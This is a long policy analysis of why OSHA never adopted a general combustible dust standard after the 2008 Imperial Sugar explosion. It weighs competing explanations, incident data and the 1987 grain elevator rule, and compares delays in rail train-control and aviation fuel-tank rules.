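One common explanation for weak safety rules is that their costs fall on a few firms while their benefits are spread thinly over many people. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. The benefits of a dust rule fit this explanation well. Even among the workers in OSHA's broad table, the average career risk is about 1 in 78,000, and nobody knows which of them a rule would save.

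The costs fit Olson's theory less well, since they would fall on as many as 200,000 workplaces in dozens of industries. Olson explained such cases by arguing that groups formed for other purposes can lobby as a sideline. The trade associations that opposed H.R. 5522 already had staff, members and contacts in Congress, which may be why car dealers took a position on dust. But unions are also groups of this kind. They petitioned OSHA within two weeks of the explosion, and their side won in the House by 82 votes. Organised opposition and a veto threat can explain why there was no law in 2008, but they explain much less about the next eight years, when OSHA could have proposed a rule without the Chamber's consent.

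Another explanation is capture, in which an industry's influence over its regulator leads the regulator to serve the industry's interests. In 2008 Foulke and the Chamber made very similar arguments, and OSHA had issued only one new chemical standard since 2001, under a court order. Capture could explain this, but so could an administration's sincere dislike of regulation, and the public record of the debate is not enough to tell which.

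Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for what happened after 2009. Barab had spent much of his career working for unions and for the agencies and lawmakers who wanted the rule. OSHA issued the silica standard despite strong industry opposition. It also classified combustible dust as a hazardous chemical in its rule on warning workers, and defeated an industry court challenge to that decision in 2014.

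The chemical industry's attitude to the CSB is further evidence against a simple version of capture. The American Chemistry Council, whose members include 3M and ExxonMobil, told Bloomberg Government that it was lobbying both the White House and Congress to keep the Board, which for once put the industry on the same side as the United Steelworkers. An industry that controlled its overseers would presumably be glad to lose one that publishes its mistakes. However, the Board cannot fine anyone and its reports give companies free expert advice, so a company could easily want the Board to survive and still oppose the rules it recommends. The Council also represents large chemical firms, which have little in common with a five-person pellet mill.

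Scarce staff and attention best explain why the dust rule stalled during the Obama years. OSHA normally assigned about five people to a standard, dust was unusually complicated, and other rules were nearer completion and would save more lives. Attention also fades after a disaster. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that makes people notice a known hazard. Imperial Sugar was one, and the House passed a dust bill 83 days later. The smaller Hoeganaes fires of 2011 did not speed up the rule.

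A lack of resources does not explain why OSHA failed to write a dust standard in the Bush years. Mirer testified in 2007 that the agency had the staff and money to write standards but that its leaders would not let the staff do it. The missing research might not have been expensive either. The Congressional Budget Office allowed just $1 million for the economic and feasibility studies behind a final dust standard. That looks low for a rule covering so many industries, but OSHA could have afforded several times as much over eight years if its leaders had made dust a priority.

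A legal quirk may have made a dust rule easier to delay. OSHA already had exposure limits for silica and beryllium dating from the early 1970s. Barab explained that OSHA cannot use the General Duty Clause to demand a safer limit while an outdated one remains in force, so only a new rule could protect workers. Most industries had no specific dust standard, so inspectors could already use the clause against dust hazards. As the dust rule stalled, OSHA relied more on inspections and guidance.

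## Did inspections, guidance and voluntary codes do the job without a rule?

The Bush administration had already argued in 2008 that inspections and guidance were enough. When the White House threatened to veto the dust bill, it said OSHA enforced seventeen standards that "collectively provide protections against combustible dust hazards".

There is a respectable case that inspections, guidance and voluntary codes did the job without a rule. Engineers had worked out the safeguards long before, and the NFPA had written them down. According to OSHA, a large majority of state and local governments had made the NFPA's dust codes law, because both model fire codes used in the United States require them. Inspectors could use the General Duty Clause to act on serious hazards that the standards did not cover. Imperial Sugar was also breaking rules that already applied to it, so a sceptic could doubt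 that it would have obeyed another. Didion Milling's corn mill exploded even though OSHA's grain rule covered it.

Dust explosions also kill few people, and a rule for every workplace in OSHA's table would probably have cost more than it saved. If OSHA could use existing law against the most dangerous plants, it was reasonable not to write a new rule.

### What the standards leave out

In 2009 OSHA gave eleven examples of existing standards that apply to dust. Five cover particular industries: paper mills, bakeries, sawmills, power plants and grain handling. The other six cover matters common to most factories, such as housekeeping, electrical equipment, forklifts and welding.

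The electrical and forklift rules help keep those machines from igniting dust, but OSHA said that no standard covered friction, mechanical sparks or open flames. The CSB never established what ignited the sugar at Port Wentworth, but OSHA's summary of the CSB's findings gives the most likely source as an overheated conveyor bearing, which would be a case of friction.

The housekeeping rule probably does the most good, because it removes the settled dust that feeds secondary explosions. But it applies only to dust that has already escaped, so it doesn't require a plant to stop leaks or deal with fuel inside a machine. At Didion, the CSB found that both the product and the dust could burn, so sweeping the floor could not have removed the fuel from the milling equipment.

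A dust collector gathers fine particles in a closed casing, which provides both the fuel and the confinement for an explosion. According to Processing Magazine's *2022 Combustible Dust Incident Report summary*, collectors were the leading source of the dust fires and explosions that Dust Safety Science recorded worldwide in 2022, accounting for 24%. OSHA acknowledged that its standards did not address the remedies, such as vents and suppression systems.

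The 2012 labelling rule requires suppliers to warn buyers if a product can form explosive dust, and employers to pass the information on to workers. The CSB had asked that the rule include materials that become dusty only when a customer processes them. The warnings help a factory that buys resin powder more than a sawmill, which makes its own dust and has no supplier to warn it. A plant can also obey the rule in full without having explosion vents.

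### What an inspector has to prove

For those hazards OSHA has to use the General Duty Clause. One of the violations it most often cited under the clause in its dust inspections was a dust collector inside a building without a vent or suppression system. To cite an employer for this, OSHA must first show that there is a hazard, which usually means having a laboratory test whether the dust can explode and showing that people work within reach of a blast. It must also show that the hazard was recognized. If the manager did not know about the danger, OSHA can point to an NFPA code as evidence that the industry did. It must then show that an explosion would probably kill or seriously injure someone, and that a vent or another remedy would work on that collector at an affordable cost. The employer can contest each of these points. If a standard required vents, OSHA would mainly have to prove that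 the standard applied, that the vent was missing, that workers were exposed and that the employer could have known.

Under the inspection programme begun in October 2007, federal and state inspectors made 813 visits from November 2007 to February 2009 and cited 3,662 violations, about four and a half per visit. Federal inspectors often had to use the General Duty Clause, issuing 24 citations under it for every 100 visits, compared with 3.5 in OSHA's other inspections.

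These figures support both sides. OSHA could use the clause against dust, often and quickly. But its 160 citations under the clause drew on 32 codes and standards from six organisations, so a plant manager could not easily have known beforehand which ones OSHA would apply. Ten of the twelve most common violations concerned the design of buildings and equipment, which the ordinary standards barely cover.

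The programme also reached too few plants, which was a bigger weakness. According to EHS Today's *Combustible Dust National Emphasis Program Revised by OSHA*, the agency made about 600 inspections a year under the programme from 2007 until the 2023 revision. At that rate it would take 50 years to visit the 30,000 employers OSHA suspected of having a dust hazard, and about 170 years to visit the 103,000 plants in the industries with the most incidents per plant. Inspectors can start with the worst industries, but they cannot know which plant within an industry is the worst.

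Fines add little pressure. Dust Safety Science put OSHA's initial penalties for dust violations in 2022 at more than $1 million. Spread over the 30,000 suspected employers, that is about $33 each, whereas a rule could have cost each of them as much as $4,200 a year and still broken even. An employer that OSHA cites must also fix the hazard, which usually costs more than the fine. But the CSB's 2023 request for follow-up inspections suggests that OSHA often did not find out whether employers had done so. A new standard alone would not have solved this, since OSHA would have had the same number of inspectors, but it would have made each case easier to prove and given uninspected plants exact instructions.

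OSHA's revised dust directive of 30 January 2023 replaced the 2008 version and has no end date. States that run their own workplace safety programmes had to adopt it or an equivalent by 30 July 2023. OSHA's *Federal Program Change Summary Reports* (2023) show that Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa and several others adopted it unchanged, while Arizona and California chose to write their own versions. OSHA still listed the directive as its dust enforcement programme in July 2026.

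### Codes, insurers and fire inspectors

The NFPA's codes cover nearly everything that OSHA's standards omit, and large companies and engineering consultants use them widely. They were difficult for a small plant to follow. The 2006 edition of NFPA 654, the main one, required compliance with 36 other NFPA standards, many of which referred to still more. The five dust codes also differed. For example, only three had provisions on drive belts.

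NFPA 660, which merged the earlier combustible dust codes, should make them easier to follow. Its definition of combustible dust, as given in Occupational Health & Safety's *Building a Stronger Combustible Dust Safety Program* (2026), has no size limit and includes dusts that can cause a flash fire without an explosion, so the code covers fires like the three at Hoeganaes. The NFPA usually updates its codes every three years, whereas OSHA cannot legally write a rule that automatically adopts each new edition. Leaving the details to a private body therefore makes them easier to keep current, but this doesn't help a plant whose managers have never heard of the code.

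Insurers have a financial reason to prevent explosions because they pay for the wrecked building. They can send engineers, raise premiums or refuse cover without having to prove anything in court. FM Global, a large property insurer, publishes technical advice on dust that was among the eleven documents OSHA's inspectors relied on most often under the General Duty Clause. But insurers can act only on hazards their engineers notice, and the CSB's 2006 study found that insurers' inspectors, like government ones, had often failed to identify the dust hazard at plants that later exploded. Insurers also have less at stake than society does, because workers' compensation pays a dead worker's family far less than the $13.7 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life.

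State and local fire codes are supposed to make the NFPA's advice binding, but about fifteen months before the Imperial Sugar explosion, the CSB called their enforcement "inconsistent and largely ineffective." Georgia's fire code already required the refinery to follow NFPA 61, the code for food plants, yet nobody enforced it, and the sugar on the floor was sometimes knee-deep. Fire inspectors spend much of their time on exits, alarms and sprinklers, and few have the training to judge whether a conveyor or dust collector is safe.

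### Georgia acts alone

Georgia responded within a month, when its insurance and fire commissioner, John Oxendine, issued an emergency rule on 7 March 2008. "We felt like we could not rely on OSHA," he said, according to Claims Journal (2008). He thought the rule might cover thousands of plants. Its main requirements were that plants handling combustible solids register with the state by 1 July, submit safety data sheets, write emergency plans, train workers every month and follow numerous NFPA standards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Georgia Issues Combustible Dust Safety Regulation* (2008).

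The emergency rule was to last six months while Oxendine's office prepared a permanent one. The permanent rule, the Georgia Safety Fire Commissioner's *Rules and Regulations for Loss Prevention Due to Combustible Dust Explosions*, lists 64 industries, from sugar refining to coffin making. It replaced monthly training with annual training and monthly notices about hazards. Each plant must certify every year that it has provided the training and notices, and must keep records of changes to its equipment, processes and materials. The state planned to phase in registration by industry and to send the first notices by 1 July 2010, two years after the deadline in the emergency rule.

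The rule is a serious attempt, but it has large gaps. Unless a provision specifies otherwise, the codes do not apply to buildings and equipment that existed before 7 March 2008. A plant that modifies its equipment must bring the modified part up to code, so the rule would have covered a change like Imperial Sugar's newly enclosed conveyor, but an old plant that changes nothing is exempt from most of the building and equipment requirements. The rule also defines combustible dust as particles of 420 microns or smaller, a limit that NFPA 654 had already dropped. Cities and counties may enforce the rule but need not, and much the same weakness let Imperial Sugar ignore the earlier code.

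Georgia's Office of Insurance and Safety Fire Commissioner still maintains the rule and a website where plants register. It is hard to tell whether the rule has prevented any explosions. Georgia had two of the 16 dust incidents that the CSB recorded nationally from 2006 until the emergency rule, and three of the 89 from then to the end of 2017. The share fell, but a difference of one or two incidents could easily be luck.

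### The counts since 2006

If federal measures had done the job, dust incidents across the country should have become rarer or less deadly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Dust Incidents 2006–2017* gives the date and the number of deaths for each of its 105 cases, which add up as follows:

| Year | Fires and explosions | Fatal ones | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
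| 2008 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| 2009 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 2011 | 20 | 7 | 16 |
| 2012 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2013 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2016 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2017 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Incidents fell from 69 in the first six years to 36 in the last six, a drop that chance alone would very rarely produce. But nearly all the decline was in nonfatal incidents, which are the easiest to miss, so it may overstate the improvement. The number of fatal incidents hardly changed, going from 15 to 13. Deaths fell by about half, from 39 to 20, but 14 of the 39 were at Imperial Sugar.

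The way incidents were recorded could explain some of the decline. The Board listed an incident only if it had an official record that dust was involved, and some recent records may not yet have been available when it compiled the list in 2018. The inspection programme may also have inflated the earlier numbers, because inspectors newly trained to recognise dust would have recorded more fires as dust fires. But in January 2015 OSHA began requiring employers to report every accident that put a worker in hospital, rather than only those that hospitalised three or more. That should have raised the Board's counts, and they did not rise, which is some evidence that the decline was real.

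The older list, for 1980 to 2005, is a poor baseline because it left out the grain facilities covered by OSHA's grain rule, while the newer list includes some of them. Two of these, the Kansas grain company and Didion Milling, account for 11 of the newer list's 59 deaths. Without them, the newer list averages four deaths a year, slightly below the older list's 4.6. One bad accident more or less could account for a difference that small.

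Purdue University counts explosions at grain elevators, mills and similar plants. Its yearly totals from 2016 to 2025 were 5, 7, 12, 11, 8, 7, 10, 9, 9 and 7, or 43 in the first five years and 42 in the last five. The seven explosions in 2025 were below the ten-year average of 8.5 but injured ten people, up from two in 2024, according to Feed & Grain's *US grain dust explosions decline in 2025 but fatalities and injuries increase*.

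Dust Safety Science, which covers all industries, found far more explosions than the Board did, an average of 29 a year in the United States over the seven years to 2022. Its managing director, Chris Cloney, and its technical writer, Rose Keefe, said even this was probably a bare minimum because most incidents go unreported. The group has kept records only since 2016, according to Canadian Biomass' *Dust Safety Science releases 2021 mid-year incident report* (2021), and it logs incidents when its staff find them or receive reports. Its totals therefore depend partly on how hard people look, and could rise or fall because of a change in staff or news coverage.

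Deaths are harder to miss, and Dust Safety Science recorded between one and seven a year. The Board's list shows between zero and six in every year except 2008 and 2011. So about as many people died in an ordinary year after a decade of inspections as at the beginning. Deaths may have fallen slightly, but the figures do not show a drop large enough to have made a rule unnecessary.

### Did the partial measures take the pressure off?

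Partial measures can weaken the demand for a rule even if they do little to reduce the hazard. Officials who can list what they are already doing are harder to accuse of neglect, and campaigners have less to ask for each time an agency grants one of their requests. Writing guidance also takes up staff time that could go to writing the rule.

In 2008 the Bush administration cited the seventeen existing standards as part of its argument against the dust bill. OSHA's head, Edwin Foulke, had made a similar case to the CSB. The House passed the bill anyway.

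Under President Obama, inspections at first helped the case for a rule. In its 2009 notice, OSHA argued that the heavy use of the General Duty Clause "suggests the need for a comprehensive OSHA standard". The National Law Review reported that OSHA turned to other measures as the rulemaking dragged on, citing the new hazard class for dust and enforcement guidance from May 2015. OSHA had already been postponing the small business panel since 2011, and it moved the rule to its long-term list six months before issuing that guidance. The guidance therefore seems to have filled a gap left by the stalled rule rather than caused the stall.

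When OSHA withdrew the rule in 2017, it cited resource constraints and other priorities, according to the CSB. It did not claim that its inspections and the labelling rule had made a standard unnecessary, which also suggests they had not. The Board kept asking for a standard even after OSHA had done the other things the Board wanted. The inspections may still have made the rule easier to drop, since hundreds of visits a year would continue without it. That is an inference from the timing, and OSHA did not give it as a reason.

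## Why did grain elevators get a rule when other dusty plants did not?

OSHA first tried to control dust in grain elevators without a rule, as it later did in other industries. In the late 1970s it issued a hazard alert, offered free consultations and cited dusty elevators under the General Duty Clause. Most of the citations failed, according to the federal appeals court that later reviewed the grain rule (*National Grain and Feed Association v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, 5th Cir. 1989). Employers generally won by arguing that OSHA had not proved that the dust it cited could cause an explosion. In one case OSHA could not show that the industry recognised even a layer of 1/8 to 1/4 inch (3 to 6 mm) as a hazard.

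A grain elevator stores grain in tall bins. A bucket elevator, which is a belt of buckets running inside a vertical casing, lifts the grain to the top. Dust fills the casing, and a slipping belt or an overheated bearing can ignite it.

Between 21 and 28 December 1977, five explosions at grain plants killed 59 people. Of these, 36 died at an export elevator in Westwego, Louisiana, and 18 at another in Galveston, Texas, according to GAO's *Grain Dust Explosions* (1979). Thirteen of the dead were Department of Agriculture grain inspectors.

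On 30 December OSHA met industry experts and senior officials from the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency, according to OSHA (1978). Congress held hearings in 1978, and three members asked GAO to investigate. GAO reported that OSHA had no standard specific to grain elevators and had not found the cause of any explosion it investigated. It also warned that a plant could comply with the existing standards and still explode.

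### Ten years from explosions to rule

OSHA paid the National Academy of Sciences to find out why grain elevators were exploding. The Academy's panel investigated 14 explosions between 1979 and 1981 and published its first report, *The Investigation of Grain Elevator Explosions* (1980), before finishing its work. OSHA also commissioned a study by Charles Kauffman, an explosion researcher, and Robert Hubbard, a former vice president of the grain company Cargill. They concluded that good housekeeping could have prevented 11 of the 14 secondary explosions they examined.

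OSHA published a request for information on 15 February 1980, and a group of food unions petitioned for a rule in 1981. The draft that OSHA circulated in December 1982 required cleaning wherever dust averaged 1/8 of an inch deep. The White House budget office doubted that any standard was necessary. It wanted OSHA to exempt mills and small elevators, and to drop the 1/8-inch limit or offer alternatives to it. The proposal of January 1984 let employers choose between the limit, cleaning once a shift and installing equipment that sucks dust out of the air. OSHA received 5,000 comments on the proposal, held 11 days of hearings and published the final rule on 31 December 1987.

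OSHA issued the grain rule 94 months after its request for information, one month longer than GAO's average for OSHA standards. But it proposed the rule after only 47 months. At that pace, it would have proposed the general dust rule in September 2013, more than three years before President Obama left office.

Presidential politics also fails to explain why grain got a rule. OSHA proposed and finished it under President Reagan, who had promised to cut regulation. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) counted it among only a few standards that OSHA issued under Reagan. He also found that the NFPA's code for grain elevators was generally lax because it concentrated on ignition sources and neglected dust control. OSHA therefore had a gap to fill, while in other industries the NFPA's codes already dealt with dust thoroughly and officials could cite them.

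The final rule required every covered plant to have a written housekeeping programme, an emergency plan, annual training, regular maintenance and permits for welding. Grain elevators also had to clean up immediately if dust was more than 1/8 of an inch deep in "priority" areas: within 35 feet (11 metres) of an indoor bucket elevator, and on the floors of enclosed areas containing grinders or dryers. Bucket elevators needed devices that stopped them when the belt slowed, but small grain elevators could inspect the belt daily instead.

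### The fight over an eighth of an inch

Unions and the industry both sued over the 1/8-inch dust limit. The unions wanted it applied throughout every elevator, and in mills too. The industry's National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA) wanted no limit at all. It pointed out that a layer of 1/100 of an inch could spread a flame, so a plant could meet the limit and still be dangerous. OSHA agreed that 1/8 of an inch was not a safe level, but had chosen it because workers could see, measure and remove that much dust. The court accepted that a limit only had to reduce the risk substantially.

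The court also held that a safety rule's expected costs must be reasonably related to its expected benefits, though OSHA did not have to do a formal cost-benefit analysis. The unions had argued that the law required as much protection as was feasible, but OSHA replied that this duty covered only hazards such as toxic substances. The judges wrote that they might have sided with the unions if they were reading the law afresh, but they deferred to OSHA. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to agencies in this way, so a court could apply a different test to a future dust rule.

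OSHA lost in court over its estimate of how fast workers can clean. Cleaning was the largest cost for elevators, and the agency had assumed that a worker could clean 8,100 square feet (about 750 square metres) an hour. It based this on one study of vacuuming in a factory and another of vacuuming carpets. In three studies of grain plants, two of them commissioned by OSHA, the rate was 1,500 square feet an hour or less. The court suspended the 1/8-inch dust limit until OSHA reconsidered whether elevators could afford it.

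OSHA's *Grain Handling Facilities; Grain Dust; Priority Housekeeping Areas; Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1989) again concluded that they could. The court accepted this in April 1990, and the limit took effect that August. The judges had also told OSHA to consider applying the limit to whole elevators. The agency declined in *Grain Handling Facilities* (1994), partly because most small elevators had little floor space outside the priority areas and it saw no evidence of extra benefit.

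This dispute was about a single figure in one industry, and there was good evidence on it. OSHA's contractors had visited 18 grain plants, and the industry's consultants had surveyed 812. For a general dust rule, OSHA would have needed comparable figures for around forty industry groups.

### How many deaths did the rule prevent?

OSHA reviewed the grain rule in 2003 by comparing average deaths before and after it. Explosions killed 7.3 people a year from 1958 to 1987 and 2.3 a year from 1988 to 1998. OSHA reported a 70% fall and concluded that the rule had prevented five deaths a year.

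This method credits the rule with everything that changed after 1987, and the result depends heavily on one terrible year. Of the 218 deaths before the rule, 65 occurred in 1977. Dividing OSHA's yearly figures into shorter periods gives a different picture:

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1975 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 21.8 |
| 1976–1982 | 26.1 | 19.0 | 55.1 |
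| 1983–1987, just before the rule | 18.6 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| 1988–1998, after the rule | 13.2 | 2.3 | 13.2 |

Deaths had already fallen from 19 a year to three before the rule existed, and chance could easily account for the further fall to 2.3. But explosions fell by 29% between the last two periods, which chance would rarely produce, so grain plants probably did become safer after 1987.

The unions also claimed a 70% drop in deaths, but their figures match a comparison of 1978–1987 with 1988–1997, which leaves out the 1977 disasters and a 1998 explosion that killed seven people. So the two estimates agree mostly by coincidence.

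The industry's own figures show an even steeper fall. According to NGFA's *Dramatic Decline in Number and Severity of Explosions*, deaths fell by 94% between 1976–1985 and 2006–2016, injuries by 79% and explosions by 58%, although plants handled 44% more grain. The earlier decade includes the worst years on record, which exaggerates the improvement. By OSHA's table, about 15 people a year died in that decade, so a 94% fall would leave about one a year. That is still about 70% below the three a year just before the rule, but the drop is spread over roughly a quarter of a century.

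Several other things were changing at the same time:

- The NGFA credits research and education as well as the rule. It issued safety guidelines in 1978 and set up a research council the same year.
- New elevators had their bucket elevators outside the main building, and engineers developed better vents and devices for suppressing explosions.
- Cheit linked the explosions of 1977 and 1978 to a boom in wheat exports, mainly to the Soviet Union, and part of the later decline to weaker grain sales. Weak sales could help explain the mid-1980s, but not the following decades, when plants handled far more grain.
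- OSHA and its state partners inspected grain industries about 830 times a year from 1979 to 1987, with a peak of 1,299 in 1984. The average after the rule was about 430.

The long rulemaking may have saved lives before the rule took effect, since OSHA believes that some elevators installed safeguards as soon as it proposed the rule. The proposal cannot explain why there were no deaths in 1983, the year before, but the draft that OSHA had already circulated might. The rule probably prevented between one and five explosion deaths a year, and the evidence favours the lower end.

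The rough estimate of $125 million a year in benefits from a general dust rule assumed that the rule would prevent 70% of the harm, the share the unions credited the grain rule with preventing. If it prevented only a quarter, the benefits would be about $45 million a year, and the case for the rule would be weaker. A quarter is probably too pessimistic, since many plants in other industries have not yet made the improvements that grain elevators had made by 1987.

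The grain rule also sets conditions for entering bins, where workers can sink into loose grain and suffocate. OSHA's review found that these deaths fell by 44%, from ten a year to 5.6, but the ten was a rough estimate for 1977 to 1981. OSHA's database shows about seven a year from 1984 to 1987, so the improvement was probably smaller, though some states' early records are missing. No accident report described a death where the employer had met every requirement, but 43% of the reports gave too little detail to tell.

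OSHA found no sign that the rule had harmed small firms. Small firms made up 99% of firms in the main grain trading category in both 1990 and 1996, and sales and profits rose in the three most affected industries. The figures on firm size begin two years after the rule took effect, so they would not include any business that closed immediately. The number of elevator firms with fewer than 20 employees then fell by 14% in six years, which OSHA attributed to modest consolidation. Nobody who commented on the review asked OSHA to repeal the rule, and the NGFA, which had sued over it, wanted it left unchanged.

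### Grain compared with other dusts

| | Grain | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Elevators and mills, with one leading trade association | Dozens, from sugar to tyres |
| Plants | About 15,000 | 30,000 to 427,000, depending on the definition |
| Career risk of death | About 1 in 430 | About 1 in 78,000 across OSHA's broad table |
| Worst cluster of deaths | 59 in eight days | 14 at Imperial Sugar |
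| Who died | Plant workers and 13 federal inspectors | Mostly plant workers |
| Who counted explosions | The Department of Agriculture | No agency until the CSB compiled a list |
| Research on costs | Plant visits and an industry survey | Questions in a public notice |
| General Duty Clause | Usually failed in court | OSHA used it often |

The best-supported explanation is the number of industries and plants. OSHA estimated that grain elevators and mills employed roughly 140,000 people. At 7.3 deaths a year, a worker's career risk of death was about 1 in 430, well above OSHA's one-in-a-thousand guide for significant risk. Even at the lower death rate of 1983 to 1987, the risk was about 1 in 1,000. OSHA knew how many people faced the danger, and few of them worked in plants without dust.

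A costly rule was also easier to defend when it covered a single industry. OSHA expected compliance to cost elevators $35.7 million to $63.1 million a year, or about $2,600 to $4,500 each (very roughly $7,000 to $12,000 in today's money). For the 30,000 employers that OSHA suspected of having a dust hazard, the break-even cost was only $4,200 each. The expense was justifiable for grain elevators because so many deaths occurred in so few plants. Cheit thought the data on the grain rule were weak but judged that its benefits would probably exceed its costs.

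The size of the disaster explains at most part of the difference. The 14 deaths at Imperial Sugar were enough for OSHA to announce work on a general dust rule less than 15 months later, whereas OSHA took almost 26 months after the December 1977 explosions to ask for information about grain. But the larger toll from the grain explosions may have helped OSHA finish the grain rule, especially as such explosions killed another 46 people from 1978 to 1982. By comparison, dust accidents on the CSB's list killed 27 people in the five years after Imperial Sugar.

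The effect of the inspectors' deaths is much harder to isolate. The deaths led a second department, the Department of Agriculture, to set up a task force on elevator safety. But the inspectors died in the same explosions that caused the public alarm, the congressional hearings and much of the research. Two cases cannot show whether OSHA would have written the rule if all 59 victims had worked for grain companies.

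The grain rule also faced fewer procedural requirements. OSHA finished it before Congress created the small business panels in 1996, and before the 1992 ruling on exposure limits pushed the agency to prove feasibility industry by industry. A grain rule begun in 2009 would also have needed a panel, but that panel would have had far fewer kinds of firm to consult.

The General Duty Clause may have had a perverse effect. It failed against grain elevators, so OSHA wanted a limit it could measure and enforce. In other industries, the clause worked well enough to make the lack of a standard more tolerable. This contrast fits the suspicion that partial measures made the general rule easier to drop, though a single comparison cannot prove it.

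### What the grain rule required at Didion Milling

OSHA's *Grain handling facilities* rule covers dry corn mills, including the Didion plant that exploded in 2017. Didion therefore had to train its workers, maintain its equipment and follow a written housekeeping programme. But the rule's 1/8-inch dust limit and special requirements for bucket elevators apply only to grain elevators.

In 1987 OSHA reasoned that mills were cleaner than elevators and that mill explosions nearly always began in the grinding equipment, so keeping stray metal out and maintaining the machines would prevent most of them. The Didion explosion did begin in the milling equipment, as OSHA would have expected, but the likely cause was smouldering material, which a screen for metal would not necessarily stop.

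Didion also had problems with safeguards the rule did cover. The rule requires any filter collector installed after March 1988 to be outdoors, have a suppression system or stand in a fire-resistant room vented to the outside. One of Didion's collectors had neither vents nor a suppression system, so whether it was legal depended on its age and location. Dust Safety Science reports that OSHA had cited the company in 2011 for missing explosion protection on its dust collectors. After the explosion, at least five employees pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial on charges that included lying to investigators and falsifying cleaning logs. The company agreed to pay the dead workers' estates $10.25 million, in addition to a $1 million fine.

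A written programme is of little use if the records are false and nobody checks the floor. Inspections were rare, with federal and state inspectors reaching about 4% of grain plants in 2000. OSHA had never inspected DeBruce Grain's elevator in Wichita, Kansas, for the hazards covered by the grain rule before it exploded in June 1998, killing seven people. DeBruce denied breaking the rule but paid $685,000 to settle the case.

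The rule itself also had gaps. It did not require a dust hazard analysis or an investigation of small fires, and OSHA found that a dryer at the Didion mill had caught fire two days before the explosion. The engineers who shaped the rule in the 1980s had concentrated on sweeping and ignition sources, and OSHA left those requirements largely unchanged for thirty years.

In December 2023 the CSB asked OSHA to amend the grain rule to make clear that a new general dust standard would also cover grain plants. OSHA cannot do this until it writes the general standard.

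## What ended long delays in rail and aviation safety?

The CSB has been asking for a dust standard for twenty years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and also cannot issue rules, waited nearly twice as long for a law on automatic train control.

### Train control

Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver fails to. It is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains running into work crews or through a switch left in the wrong position, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The NTSB first recommended something like it after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people and injuring 43. Over the next 50 years, it investigated more than 150 accidents that it thought train control would have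 prevented. These accidents killed nearly 300 people and injured about 6,700, according to Metro Magazine. That is about six deaths a year, not far above the 4.6 a year in the CSB's dust study, and only about two per accident.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting and ran past a red signal, according to the NTSB (2015). President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. His administration had threatened to veto the dust bill less than six months earlier.

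Congress acted quickly after the crash partly because both chambers had already passed rail safety bills, the House in October 2007 and the Senate in August 2008, and only had to settle the differences. The mandate also applied to about 40 railroads, whereas the White House expected the dust bill to affect as many as 200,000 workplaces.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, published its final rule, *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), in January 2010, only 15 months after the law. The railroads took much longer to comply. In 2015 several of them warned that they would stop running passenger trains and carrying some chemicals rather than break the law, and Congress moved the deadline to 2018, or to 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. The railroads met the last deadline, 31 December 2020. The NTSB (2021) counted 154 preventable accidents,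 the last of them in Carey, Ohio, in 2019, more than three years after the original deadline.

The FRA put the system's cost at $9.55 billion over 20 years and its safety benefits at $440 million, or about $22 of cost for each dollar of benefit. These figures come from the railroads' trade association and were republished by BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. The association commissioned a study of possible business benefits, such as running trains more efficiently, and even the most generous estimate only lowered the ratio to 11 to 1. The railroads had an interest in a high ratio, but GAO also reported the FRA's conclusion that the costs outweighed the safety benefits.

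A rough calculation gives a similar result. If train control prevented six deaths a year, it would prevent about 120 over 20 years, at a cost of about $80 million each. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13.7 million. Counting prevented injuries and damage would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

An agency that wrote such a rule by choice would have had great trouble getting it past the White House budget office. But the cost-benefit test applies only as far as the law allows, and Congress had ordered this rule. A dust rule limited to the 30,000 employers OSHA suspected of having a hazard would have been much better value and could plausibly have paid for itself.

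### Airliner fuel tanks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no such order when it dealt with fuel tank explosions. On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded that vapour in the nearly empty centre fuel tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank.

That December the NTSB asked the FAA to keep flammable vapour out of fuel tanks. One way is inerting, which means pumping in nitrogen until there is too little oxygen for a fire. The FAA addressed ignition first. Its *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required manufacturers to show that nothing in their tanks could cause a spark. Its *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension* (2004) then gave airlines four more years, until December 2008, to adopt the related maintenance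 programmes.

Cost was the main objection to inerting. Advisory groups of industry and government experts studied it for the FAA in 1998 and 2001, and both times judged that it would cost far more than it was worth. FAA engineers kept working on the problem and found that a tank could hold more oxygen than the experts had assumed and still be safe. They also found that a fairly simple device could make enough nitrogen from air the engines already supplied. These findings made inerting much cheaper.

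The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and issued the final version, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), 32 months later in July 2008. The rule did not specify which inerting equipment airlines had to use. It covered new aircraft with centre tanks like TWA 800's and gave airlines nine years to refit 2,730 existing Boeing and Airbus planes, according to Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008).

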